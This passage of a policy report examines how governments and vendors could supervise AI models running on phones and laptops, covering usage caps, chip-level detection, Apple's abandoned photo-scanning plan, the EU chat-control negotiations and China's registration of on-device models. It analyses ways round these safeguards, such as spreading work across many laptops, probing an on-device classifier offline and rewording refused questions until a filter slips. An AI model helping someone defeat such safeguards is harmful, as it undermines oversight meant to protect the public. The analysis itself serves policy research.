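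The same reply says that the operating system limits background sessions "from any model". This could matter for supervision, because since June 2026 developers have been able to use other models through the framework, including open-weight ones on the device (Apple, *Foundation Models updates*). If most apps ran their models this way, Apple could limit more than its own model. For now, developers use the framework for convenience, and an app can include its own software for running a model instead. Android apps can do the same with LiteRT, Google's software for custom models that developers put in their apps, which *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026) contrasts with AICore.

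If a government wanted a cap on use of the model that Apple or Google supplies, the company could change its quota in an update or, if it used model permits, attach an allowance to each one. Users could avoid the cap by installing an app with a different model.

### Filters and usage data

Apple filters both what an app sends to Apple's model and what the model returns. If the filter finds content Apple considers sensitive or unsafe, the app receives an error. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the filter mistakenly blocks a sentence about a television series in which an AI wants nothing to do with humans. Apple updated the filter in February 2026 to block less harmless content, but in August a developer complained in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that a harmless sporting name had triggered it.

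Developers can relax Apple's filter for some purposes, but an Apple employee warns in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that this is appropriate only in certain cases and that the model may still refuse to answer. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a contract clause that requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable use rules and keep "reasonable guardrails". Apple's developer licence allows adapters, add-ons that adjust the model for a particular task, only for purposes that those rules permit. Apple controls the App Store, so it can act against a developer who breaks these terms, but it would have more trouble noticing a breach by somebody writing a program for their own Mac.

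Google's overview leaves more to developers, who are "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps, and mentions no content filter of Google's own. Phone makers in China have less choice because the government requires filters.

Neither Google nor Apple appears to collect the prompts people give its on-device models. Google says that prompts, answers and the computation between them stay on the device, and *About Android AICore* describes the service as completely private and able to work offline. Apple asks developers to submit prompts that its filter wrongly blocked through a feedback form, which it would have little reason to do if it received prompts automatically.

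The operating system can enforce a quota by counting requests or measuring battery use on the phone and refusing requests over the limit, without sending anything to a server. This makes a rate limit much less intrusive than telemetry, but the company learns nothing about misuse that stays within the quota.

### Recognising AI work on a chip

A limit on user-installed models would have to work more like Nvidia's mining limiter, with the chip or its driver recognising AI work from the pattern of calculations.

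Ethereum mining was about as easy to recognise as any workload could be. Smith describes it as almost entirely fetching data from random places in memory, which distinguishes it from games and other computing. Smith hadn't seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. Miners also couldn't change the calculation much, because the Ethereum network accepted only correct answers to its own puzzle.

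Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of weights by the numbers that represent the text. A lot of ordinary software does the same kind of arithmetic, including DLSS, Nvidia's technique for using AI to upscale game images, which Wuebbling advertised in the announcement of the mining limiter.

A detector could look for more specific signs of a language model, which reads several gigabytes of weights repeatedly as it writes, while an image upscaler typically runs a far smaller model many times a second. This might well identify a standard program such as Ollama running a standard model. But owners can rearrange the work or use a different model and still get useful text, whereas a mining network rejects results if the calculation changes. A detector would therefore need constant updates, and Nvidia struggled to protect even a limiter aimed at a single algorithm that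 hardly changed.

Mistakes would also be more common than they were with mining. If 50 million people played computer games one evening and the detector mistook one session in a thousand for a language model, it would slow down 50,000 games. Even correct detection would cause trouble, because it would slow down games that use a small language model for their characters' dialogue, which a government would not want to ration. Apple's documentation lists game dialogue among the uses of on-device models.

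### What a cap would change on a laptop

A simple model reads all its weights from memory for each token (a word or a fragment of a word), so when it writes one answer at a time:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can write at most 100 ÷ 4 = 25 tokens a second. A million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, would take at least 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

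If a model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, the chip reads 1.5 gigabytes and the maximum rises to about 67 tokens a second. A program that writes several answers at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, which helps someone producing text in bulk more than someone waiting for one reply.

The table shows the effect of two possible caps on the laptop that generates 25 tokens a second. One slows the model to 5 tokens a second. The other stops it after 100,000 tokens in a day without slowing it. An email is assumed to be 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

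| | No cap | 5 tokens a second | 100,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email | 16 seconds | 80 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens | 7 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 minutes |
| One million tokens | 11 hours | 56 hours | just over 9 days |
| Emails in 24 hours | 5,400 | 1,080 | 250 |
| Laptops needed to match one without a cap | 1 | 5 | 22 |

The speed cap would irritate almost everyone, because 5 tokens a second is a little slower than most people read. The daily cap seems better designed, because people who ask a few dozen questions a day would never notice it, while somebody sending thousands of fraudulent emails would lose about 95% of their output. It would also stop some legitimate heavy users, such as a programmer whose coding assistant writes a lot of code or a researcher summarising thousands of documents.

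A fraudster could get round either cap by using more machines. Ten laptops capped at 5 tokens a second would together write a million tokens in about 5.6 hours, half the time one uncapped laptop takes. The 22 laptops needed to get round the daily cap would cost thousands of dollars, which might deter a teenager but probably not an organised fraud group. Fraudsters could also use older machines that don't have the cap.

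Companies that run models on servers also face this problem when customers open several accounts, but they can compare payment details and behaviour across accounts and ban all those belonging to the same customer. To enforce a cap on devices, an authority would also need telemetry to know which laptops belonged to the same person and how much text had been generated on each.

Rate limits are most useful against harm that requires generating a lot of text. An AI agent that tries to break into a computer system over many hours might use millions of tokens, and a daily cap would stretch that work over weeks unless the attacker had more machines. Someone who wants a short malicious program or a set of dangerous instructions might need only 10,000 tokens. The daily cap wouldn't slow that person down, and the speed cap would add less than half an hour.

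## Mandatory scanning: Apple's photo plan and the EU message-scanning proposal

Capping a model's output does little to stop someone who needs only one short answer. To catch that person, the device would have to examine the request and report it. The best evidence about such a requirement comes from two attempts to make personal devices report photos and messages. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse, but it had abandoned the plan by December 2022. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could force messaging services to scan for such images, and the EU was still negotiating it in early December 2026.

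Apple's plan was a form of client-side scanning (checking content on the device itself), and the Commission's proposal would have required something similar for many messaging apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it can't scan it on a server. Similarly, an AI developer can't see what people ask a model running on their own laptops.

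### How Apple's design worked

Many companies already compared photos on their servers with lists of known abuse images. Apple wanted to make the comparison without looking at anyone's other photos. Apple (2021) describes the safeguards in a review of the system's security, and Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explains the cryptography. The design had six steps:

1. Child-protection organisations turn each known image into a short number called a perceptual hash, using an Apple algorithm named NeuralHash. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash should stay the same when somebody resizes or crops the picture.
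2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied. It encrypts this list and includes it in the operating system, so every iPhone in the world has the same one.
3. When a phone is about to upload a photo to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, it computes the photo's hash and compares it with the encrypted list. A technique called private set intersection hides the result from the phone.
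4. The phone puts the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
5. Apple's server can open the vouchers for matching photos only if the account has more than a set number of matches, initially 30. Phones also create some fake vouchers, so that Apple can't count the matches in an account below the threshold.
6. An Apple employee looks at the low-resolution copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to a child-protection organisation, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

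Apple's system would not have checked photos on a phone whose owner had turned off iCloud Photos. It also couldn't have recognised a new abuse image, because the image would not have been on its list of known ones.

Apple tested NeuralHash and got three false matches among 100 million ordinary photos and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To set the threshold, it assumed a much higher error rate of one photo in a million and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

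The claim is plausible for accidental errors. At one error per million photos, an account with 20,000 photos would have 0.02 false matches on average. If errors are independent, an account would need more than five million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. The independence assumption is weak because hundreds of near-identical photos in one account could all produce the same error, though a human reviewer would probably notice.

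Pinkas, a specialist in private set intersection, supported the cryptography in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published. He wrote that the system solved a very challenging problem while keeping all other photos encrypted and private.

### The case against

Two months after Apple's announcement, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) published the main critique, *Bugs in our Pockets*, which argued that client-side scanning neither guarantees effective crime prevention nor prevents surveillance. Its fourteen authors included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key cryptography.

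Some of their evidence concerned NeuralHash itself. Outsiders took barely two weeks to extract a pre-release version that was already on iPhones. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless pictures with the same hash as a chosen target, and somebody had released a tool for making more. An attacker could send such pictures to an enemy or use them to swamp Apple's reviewers. Researchers studying other perceptual hashes found that nearly invisible changes could let 99.9% of the images they tried escape detection.

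To filter out harmless lookalikes, Apple's server would have compared flagged pictures again using a second, secret hash, and a person would have looked at them before anyone reported the account. These checks would not have helped with an abuse image altered to escape detection, because the phone would never have flagged it. The system would therefore have caught mainly careless offenders. There may be many of them, since Facebook reported over 20 million suspected cases in the United States in a single year, but Abelson and colleagues point out that nobody publishes proper figures on how many such reports lead to prosecutions.

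Their more important objection, which would apply even to a perfect hash, is that a scanner finds whatever is on its list, and only a policy decision keeps other material off that list. Apple's rule that two organisations under different governments must supply each image would not stop governments that cooperate, such as Russia and Belarus. Apple could also abandon the rule under pressure. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

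Apple answered that outsiders could check the list. It promised to publish a fingerprint of the list for each version of its operating system, and an auditor could confirm that the list contained only hashes from the participating organisations. This is a good safeguard against Apple secretly adding images, but a weaker one against a government that corrupts the organisations, because an ordinary auditor can't legally look at the original images. Apple's defence against such a government was human review, which works only if Apple is free to ignore a match that the government wants it to report.

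China set a precedent in 2009, when the government began requiring Green Dam software on all PCs sold in the country, supposedly to block pornography. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. The software was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

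Apple paused its plan in September 2021, after criticism that included a petition with more than 60,000 signatures from supporters of the digital rights group EFF. It explained its reasons only in 2023, in a letter to a child-safety organisation in which it largely accepted its critics' argument. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) quotes Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, who had concluded that the company could not scan the photos without endangering its users' security and privacy, and who wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

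Apple focused on Communication Safety, which detects nudity in pictures on children's devices and offers the child help. The detection happens on the device, and Apple learns nothing about it. As of 2023, Apple was turning the feature on by default for all child accounts.

### The case for scanning

The most prominent expert defence came from two senior British officials, Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) argued that the details of a design matter more than general principles. Computing's *UK cybersecurity experts back plan to scan phones* quotes them as finding "no reason why client-side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely". But they also said that their paper was not a full security analysis of any particular system. The paper therefore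 argues that someone could build a safe scanner. Apple's engineers had tried to build one and later gave up.

Child-protection groups accept more of the criticism than their opponents sometimes suggest. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Child safety and end-to-end encryption* describes four objections as reasonable: scanning breaks a promise to users, examines everybody to find a few criminals, adds a security weakness and could spread to other material. The group believes technical solutions could resolve or reduce all four. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Encryption Vs. Privacy* (2022), Berkeley image analysis expert Hany Farid said that British and European legislation had created the conditions for real change in how companies prevent the spread of abuse images.

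Anderson (2022), in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, welcomed Levy and Robinson's paper for widening the debate, but described the British and European plans as giving the authorities power to undermine encryption. Anderson also co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, which notes that the great majority of threats to children come from family members and others they know. Scanning for known images would do little about most of those cases, but it could help identify people who share the images, which is what most of its supporters want.

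### What the EU proposed

Mondaq's *Chat Control* summarises the Commission's proposal of 11 May 2022. The law would apply to hosting companies, messaging services and app stores. They would have to assess the risk that people use their services to share child abuse images or groom children, and take steps to reduce it. If those steps weren't enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the service to scan for up to 24 months for abuse images, or up to 12 months for grooming.

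An order could cover services with end-to-end encryption, which can't read messages in transit and so would in practice have to scan them on users' devices. The proposal was broader than Apple's plan because an order could also cover new images and grooming conversations, neither of which appears on any list.

The European Parliament decided in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took two years longer to agree a position. The member states that chaired it in turn suggested limiting scanning orders to high-risk services, or scanning on the device only if the user consented. Neither idea won enough support, because some governments were still worried about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and unreliable technology. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which then held the chair, dropped compulsory scanning and proposed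 letting services continue to scan voluntarily.

The Council adopted that approach on 26 November 2025. Critics suspected that the change was smaller than it looked. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critical news report that the text would make "voluntary" scanning a business necessity by rewarding or penalising services depending on whether they agreed to scan. Even so, dropping the duty to scan was a large retreat, since after three and a half years governments could not agree to compel scanning even for material that almost nobody defends.

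### The voluntary rules lapse and return

Voluntary scanning needs its own legal basis, because EU privacy law generally forbids services from inspecting private messages. A temporary exemption allowed it from 2021. In March 2026 the European Parliament wanted to extend the exemption only until August 2027, with a narrower scope, but couldn't agree with the Council. Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that members then rejected the Commission's longer extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The exemption expired on 3 April.

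The Council sent the matter back to Parliament for a second reading. On 9 July Parliament adopted a text that excluded services using end-to-end encryption, and two weeks later the Council accepted it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*, the new rules last until 3 April 2028. Member states were still divided. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded a statement in which France welcomed the extension but expressed "serious concern" about one of Parliament's amendments.

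Negotiations on the permanent law have been harder. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that the Council wants to let services scan all their users voluntarily, whereas Parliament wants scanning to be compulsory but limited to suspects. A sixth round of talks on 29 September settled some questions about a new EU centre against child abuse but did not resolve the dispute over scanning. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a compromise under which services would submit "search plans" setting out their technology and safeguards. Germany's negotiators weren't sure what the term meant.

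Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that by late November officials were apparently discussing how to bypass Parliament's negotiators. On 1 December, a leak showed that Ireland, which holds the presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that this change could allow client-side scanning after all.

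| Position | Must services scan? | Whose messages? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2022 | Yes, under a detection order | Users covered by the order | Included |
| Parliament, 2026 talks | Yes, if a judge approves | Suspects | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | No, but they may | All users | Excluded |
| Interim rules, July 2026 | No, but they may | All users | Excluded |
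| Irish proposal, December 2026 | No, but they may; wider detection orders also under discussion | All users | No explicit protection from voluntary scanning |

More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against the plans that week. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they believe nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below "a few percent". The chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works. The foundation's head of policy said that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. On 2 December, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported the foundation's appeal to the Irish government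 to reach agreement "without delay". Negotiators were due to meet on 8 December, but it was far from certain that they would finish.

### From photographs to prompts

The proposed EU law covers messaging services, hosting companies and app stores, so it would not regulate a model that answers its owner offline. But Apple's plan and the EU proposal are useful evidence about what would happen if a government required on-device models to report dangerous requests.

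The first difficulty is that dangerous requests can't be put on a list. Apple's system checked whether a photo matched one that investigators had already seen. Somebody who wants help with malware can phrase the request in endless ways, and an honest security engineer might use the same words. The closest equivalent to a known photo would be a known model file, such as one covered by Britain's offence on models made to generate child-abuse images, but its owner could alter its fingerprint by changing a few weights. To judge requests, a device would need a classifier trained on examples to estimate whether new text is dangerous.

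Scanning for keywords would work even less well. Abelson and colleagues mention a list of about 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search for talk of drugs and guns. They expect that scanning everybody's phone for these words would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Even a very good classifier would produce an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose that a billion people use on-device models and each of them writes 20 prompts a day:

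1,000,000,000 × 20 = 20 billion prompts a day

If almost all the prompts are harmless and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of those, the result is:

20,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 20 million false flags a day

At one minute per flag, a reviewer could check 480 in an eight-hour day, so the false flags alone would require about 42,000 reviewers every day. Facebook had about 15,000 human moderators in 2020. The error rate is also optimistic. At 2%, which is closer to what the scientists consider possible in their letter for new images and grooming, there would be 400 million false flags a day.

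Most flags would concern innocent people even if dangerous prompts were fairly common. If one prompt in 100,000 were dangerous, people would send 200,000 dangerous prompts a day. A classifier that caught 90% of them would correctly flag 180,000, but it would also produce 20 million false flags, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

If errors were random, a threshold of 30 flags, like Apple's, would usually prevent any false accusations in a year, even across a billion users. At the 0.1% false-flag rate, a person who writes 20 prompts a day would collect about seven false flags in that time, and the chance of reaching 30 would be roughly one in four billion.

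Classifier errors aren't random, though. A crime novelist, a nurse who asks about overdoses or a teacher of computer security would trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of such people's prompts. Each would collect about 73 false flags a year, so nearly all of them would pass the threshold. If one user in a thousand were in this position, the system would report about a million innocent people a year. A threshold suited Apple's plan because Apple was looking for collections of images, but someone who asked an AI model only a few dangerous questions would stay below it.

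The harm from an error also depends on what the device does next. When Apple's filter for its on-device language model wrongly blocks a harmless sentence, it annoys the developer. If the filter reported the sentence, somebody would have to read it and decide whether to investigate the writer. A company can therefore accept a much higher error rate from a classifier that only refuses requests than from one that reports people. This makes the Communication Safety approach, in which the device intervenes and Apple learns nothing, far easier to apply to vendor-controlled models than the photo plan.

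A classifier on the device would also be easier to defeat than one on a server. NeuralHash was public within weeks, and an attacker who had the prompt classifier could try different wordings offline until one passed. Abelson and colleagues think the only real defence against model extraction is to run the model on a server and watch for suspicious queries, which isn't possible when it runs on the attacker's own machine.

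### Where the reporting code would go

*Bugs in our Pockets* distinguishes three places on a device where a scanner could run, and they correspond quite well to the ways people run AI models.

The scanner could be part of each app, but Abelson and colleagues point out that a user could then escape it by switching apps, for example from WhatsApp to Signal. Users of AI apps could do the same more easily, because a local model, unlike a messaging app, is just as useful if none of their friends have it.

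It could instead be part of a shared service that apps call, which is roughly how Apple's photo plan worked. For AI, Apple or Google could use an update to add it to the system services through which apps reach Apple's model or Gemini Nano. Apple made the photo scan a condition of storing photos in iCloud. A model on the phone needs no upload, so the company would need another condition, such as renewing a model permit only after the phone had sent its reports.

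A user-installed model need not contain any reporting code. The code would have to be in the program that runs the weights, and anyone can modify an open-source program or use a version from before the rule. A government could require the developers of popular programs such as Ollama to add reporting. That might work for people who never change their settings, but anyone with something to hide would switch to another program.

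To reach those people, the scanner would have to be in the operating system, where it could read whatever the owner typed into any program. Abelson and colleagues compare a scanner at that level to the software police install on suspects' phones with a warrant. That software can copy files, record passwords and turn on the microphone. A flaw in the scanner would expose every device that had it. PC owners could still avoid it by replacing the operating system.

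## China's registration of AI models on phones

China requires filters in the AI models that phone makers build into their devices. Before offering a service to the public, a company must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and show that the model refuses forbidden questions. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published its first list of registered generative AI services that run on smartphones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator had never before cleared models made specifically for phones.

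The list has seven entries, all vendor-controlled models. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly digest of the Beijing law firm 植德律师事务所, names them as Apple Intelligence, Huawei's Xiaoyi AI, Oppo's AndesGPT, Vivo's BlueLM, Xiaomi's HyperAI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and a version of ByteDance's Doubao model for Nubia phones.

### What registration requires

The legal basis is a set of interim measures on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 2 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), applies them to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and doesn't distinguish between models on servers and models on phones. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as 解 and 赵 explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).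 The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reads that condition broadly. By December 2025 its general register, which includes ordinary chatbots, held more than 700 products, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

In practice this process works much like a licence, because a company can't launch without completing it, although the Chinese term means "filing", which suggests that a company only has to notify the regulator.

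Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out how to assess a service. The "T" means that it is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that ignored it would probably struggle to persuade the regulator that its service was safe. The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the same standards committee published in 2024. The table gives the main figures from the 2024 document and shows how well each requirement suits a model on a phone.

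| Requirement | Figures in TC260-003 | On a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable | No different, because the check comes before release |
| Test questions | A bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks; in a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of answers must be acceptable | No different, if the tests use the version that ships |
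| Refusals | The model refuses at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones | No different before release, but owners can keep trying afterwards |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 words, with weekly updates | Needs a regular connection |
| Repeat offenders | Suspend a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day | Needs a count on the phone, or reports to the company |

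The 31 risks are mostly about content. They include obscenity, discrimination, ethnic hatred, inciting subversion and breaches of other people's privacy. This is a much wider range than Apple's photo plan, which covered one kind of illegal image. It also differs somewhat from the American and British worry about hacking, since a model could do well on these tests and still be useful to someone writing malware.

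The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, because without it a company could pass with a model that refuses everything. Many of the permitted questions concern Chinese history, culture and politics, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

The last two rows show how far the authors had servers in mind. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of forbidden questions, the most the standard would allow, and that each attempt is independent. A chatbot on a server that suspends users after five attempts would give a persistent user a 23% chance of at least one answer:

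1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

A model on a phone that never counts attempts lets the owner reword the question twenty times, which raises the chance to 64%:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The phone's software could do the counting itself, as it does with battery quotas.

Blocked keywords are also harder to update on phones than on servers. After a politically sensitive event, a server's operator could block its name within the hour. A phone that had been offline since before the event would not have the new keyword. Its model, trained months earlier, would have no information about the event, but the owner could still paste in a banned article and ask for a summary or translation.

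Article 14 of the interim measures is also written for providers that can see users' conversations. It requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, and to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law. When the model runs offline on a phone, the provider can mostly just improve the filter in the next update.

### Apple's two years of waiting

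Apple's case is the best documented, partly because the company took so long to get approval. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's operating systems, first reached American iPhones in October 2024 with iOS 18.1, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China*. In other countries Apple had supplemented its own models with OpenAI's and Google's, but neither company offers its models in China.

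In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local firm, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Device makers could expect a simple process if they used a Chinese model that the regulator had already approved. Apple reportedly talked to Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. By February 2025 it had reportedly chosen Alibaba as its main partner, with Baidu in a smaller role.

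The companies then submitted products to the CAC, but the applications stalled. iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that linked the delay to the trade dispute between China and the United States. If that is right, the regulator was also using approval as leverage in the dispute, and a better filter would not have helped Apple.

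Apple Intelligence appeared on some mainland iPhones without approval on 31 March 2026, and owners could switch it on for a few hours before it disappeared. Apple blamed a software glitch and said it had fixed the problem quickly. City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official* reports that even people who had already downloaded the model lost access. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* thought Apple could face administrative penalties. The episode showed that Apple could withdraw an on-device model from phones across a country within a day.

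Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) dates Apple's registration to 8 July, a week before the CAC published the list. A Shanghai subsidiary of Apple applied, according to 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27开发者预览版Beta 4发布* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Apple then needed approval from a second regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In October the ministry cleared Alibaba's models for use on iPhones as part of the phones' network access permits, which phones legally need before they go on sale. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* attributes this to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

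On 31 October Apple announced that developers could test Apple Intelligence for mainland China from 4 November and that the public would get it in December with iOS 27.3. Apple released a third test version on 1 December, and 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) reported that the public release was still due that month. Apple Intelligence had therefore not launched for ordinary users in mainland China as of early December.

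The version they are due to get includes live translation, notification summaries, a tool for removing objects from photos, and help with rewriting and proofreading, but not the new Siri that Apple presented in June 2026. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple's image generator will also be missing.

### What Apple and Alibaba have confirmed

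Much of the detail about Apple's filter comes from unnamed sources. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* summarises the original account, a Bloomberg report from February 2025. Apple would use its own models on the device, and Alibaba's software would censor and filter their output. According to reports from that time, the AI features would also switch off if the filter was out of date and stay off until the phone had fetched a new one.

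TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) describes a privacy notice for mainland users, found in a test version of iOS 27 in August 2026, that mentions a "security mechanism" from an unnamed local company. The same month, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* repeats that report. Two state media articles, Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026) and China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), carry the official statements of 31 October.

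| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The CAC has registered Apple's on-device service | The regulator, July 2026 |
| The features use Apple's own models, and Alibaba's Qwen is an optional addition | Apple and Alibaba, October 2026 |
| The phone asks permission before it sends anything to Qwen | Apple and Alibaba, October 2026 |
| Alibaba won't train its models on these requests | Alibaba, October 2026 |
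| A local company provides a security mechanism that downloads and updates itself | Text in a test version of iOS 27, August 2026 |
| On-device requests go neither to Apple nor to that company | The same text |
| Alibaba's software filters the output of Apple's models | Unnamed sources, February 2025 |
| The features stop if the filter is out of date | Unnamed sources, early 2025 |
| Apple trained a separate model for China | Unnamed sources, August 2026 |

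The text in the test version matches the main point of the 2025 reports, that a Chinese company's filter runs on the phone and updates automatically. It doesn't identify the company or mention a switch-off. Still, a switch-off would be a natural way to comply with the rule on weekly keyword updates, because a company can't otherwise ensure that a phone has a recent list. It would work like a short-term permit for the model, renewed only if the filter is current.

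If the privacy notice is accurate, the filter blocks answers but doesn't report the owner. This makes it closer to Communication Safety, Apple's nudity warning for children, than to the abandoned photo plan. But the notice says that Apple collects anonymous information and shares it in aggregate. It doesn't specify what the information is or who receives it. The information could include counts of how often the filter blocks each topic, which would be useful to a censor.

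*Bugs in our Pockets* warned that only policy determines what a scanner on a phone looks for. In China the forbidden topics are political from the start, and the government can add to them. A phone's owner can't easily tell whether an update added a scam or a dissident's name to the list.

Qwen is under much closer control. According to 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026), a Chinese report on the test version, Qwen handles tasks that need a server, and the phone tells users when it passes a task on. Users can sign in through Apple or with a Qwen account. IT之家's *国行 Apple 智能首批上线核心功能汇总*, a hands-on review, found that questions about what the camera sees also go to Qwen, while image searches go to Baidu. Alibaba can filter, log and refuse these requests, as any provider with a server can. The authorities can therefore supervise the strongest model most easily, while the model that works offline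 mostly edits, summarises and translates.

### Why the scheme works on phones

China's regulator has only a few companies to deal with, because seven registrations cover most of the big phone brands. Apple's alone covers more than 110 million iPhones that can run its AI features, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia in CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*. All seven companies have offices, staff and sales in China, so the regulator can call them in for a meeting.

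The Chinese government has strong leverage over phone makers because they need its permit to sell phones. Apple could manage without AI features in China for a while, but not without selling iPhones there. Its revenue in Greater China rose by 21% in the latest quarter even though mainland customers still didn't have those features. Most countries require technical approval before a phone goes on sale, usually to check its radio, so other governments have similar leverage. Using that approval to control what an AI model may answer would be a much bigger step, and in a democracy companies could challenge it in court.

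The iPhone's locked operating system keeps owners from removing the filter. Apple Intelligence in China also requires a download of up to 7 gigabytes before it works, according to 中华网, so even owners who plan to use it offline must first connect to Apple's servers. Apple can then check the phone's region, refuse the request or supply the latest filter.

App stores also block AI apps that lack the required approvals. In July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT or similar services because they lacked the required licences, 解 and 赵 report. Huawei's store now specifically checks whether a generative AI app has completed its registration. It added this check during a CAC clean-up campaign that began in April 2026 and whose first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents that broke the rules,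 according to 植德律师事务所. That figure shows that enforcement was energetic, but also that thousands of unregistered or badly filtered products had reached the public despite the registration system.

The rules burden foreign companies most. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia told AFP that "compliance costs", not slow research, had delayed Apple, and called Apple's partnership a "structural concession" over who controls AI on the company's phones. Chinese phone makers had offered AI features for some time before Apple's trial began. The rules therefore also helped domestic industry, which makes them easier for a government to keep, but a country without its own phone makers would find them harder to copy.

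Imported phones are a small gap in China's registration system. According to BGR's summary of the 2025 reports, the Chinese requirements would apply only to devices bought in China, so iPhones bought abroad would keep the original version. Apple Intelligence already works in Hong Kong, a short train ride from Shenzhen. The October announcement offers the Qwen features to people in China who bought a capable iPhone, or whose phone region and Apple account are both set to China, and the companies have not explained how they will treat every foreign model. Imported phones are probably a small minority, and a regulator mainly concerned with mass opinion can tolerate them.

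### The same models on a PC

The gap is much bigger on computers, and Chinese companies supply models that people can run there. Alibaba, whose Qwen model will answer iPhone users' questions, also publishes the weights of many Qwen models. A student in Shanghai can download one to a laptop and run it in Ollama with no account, no limit on attempts and no filter that updates every week.

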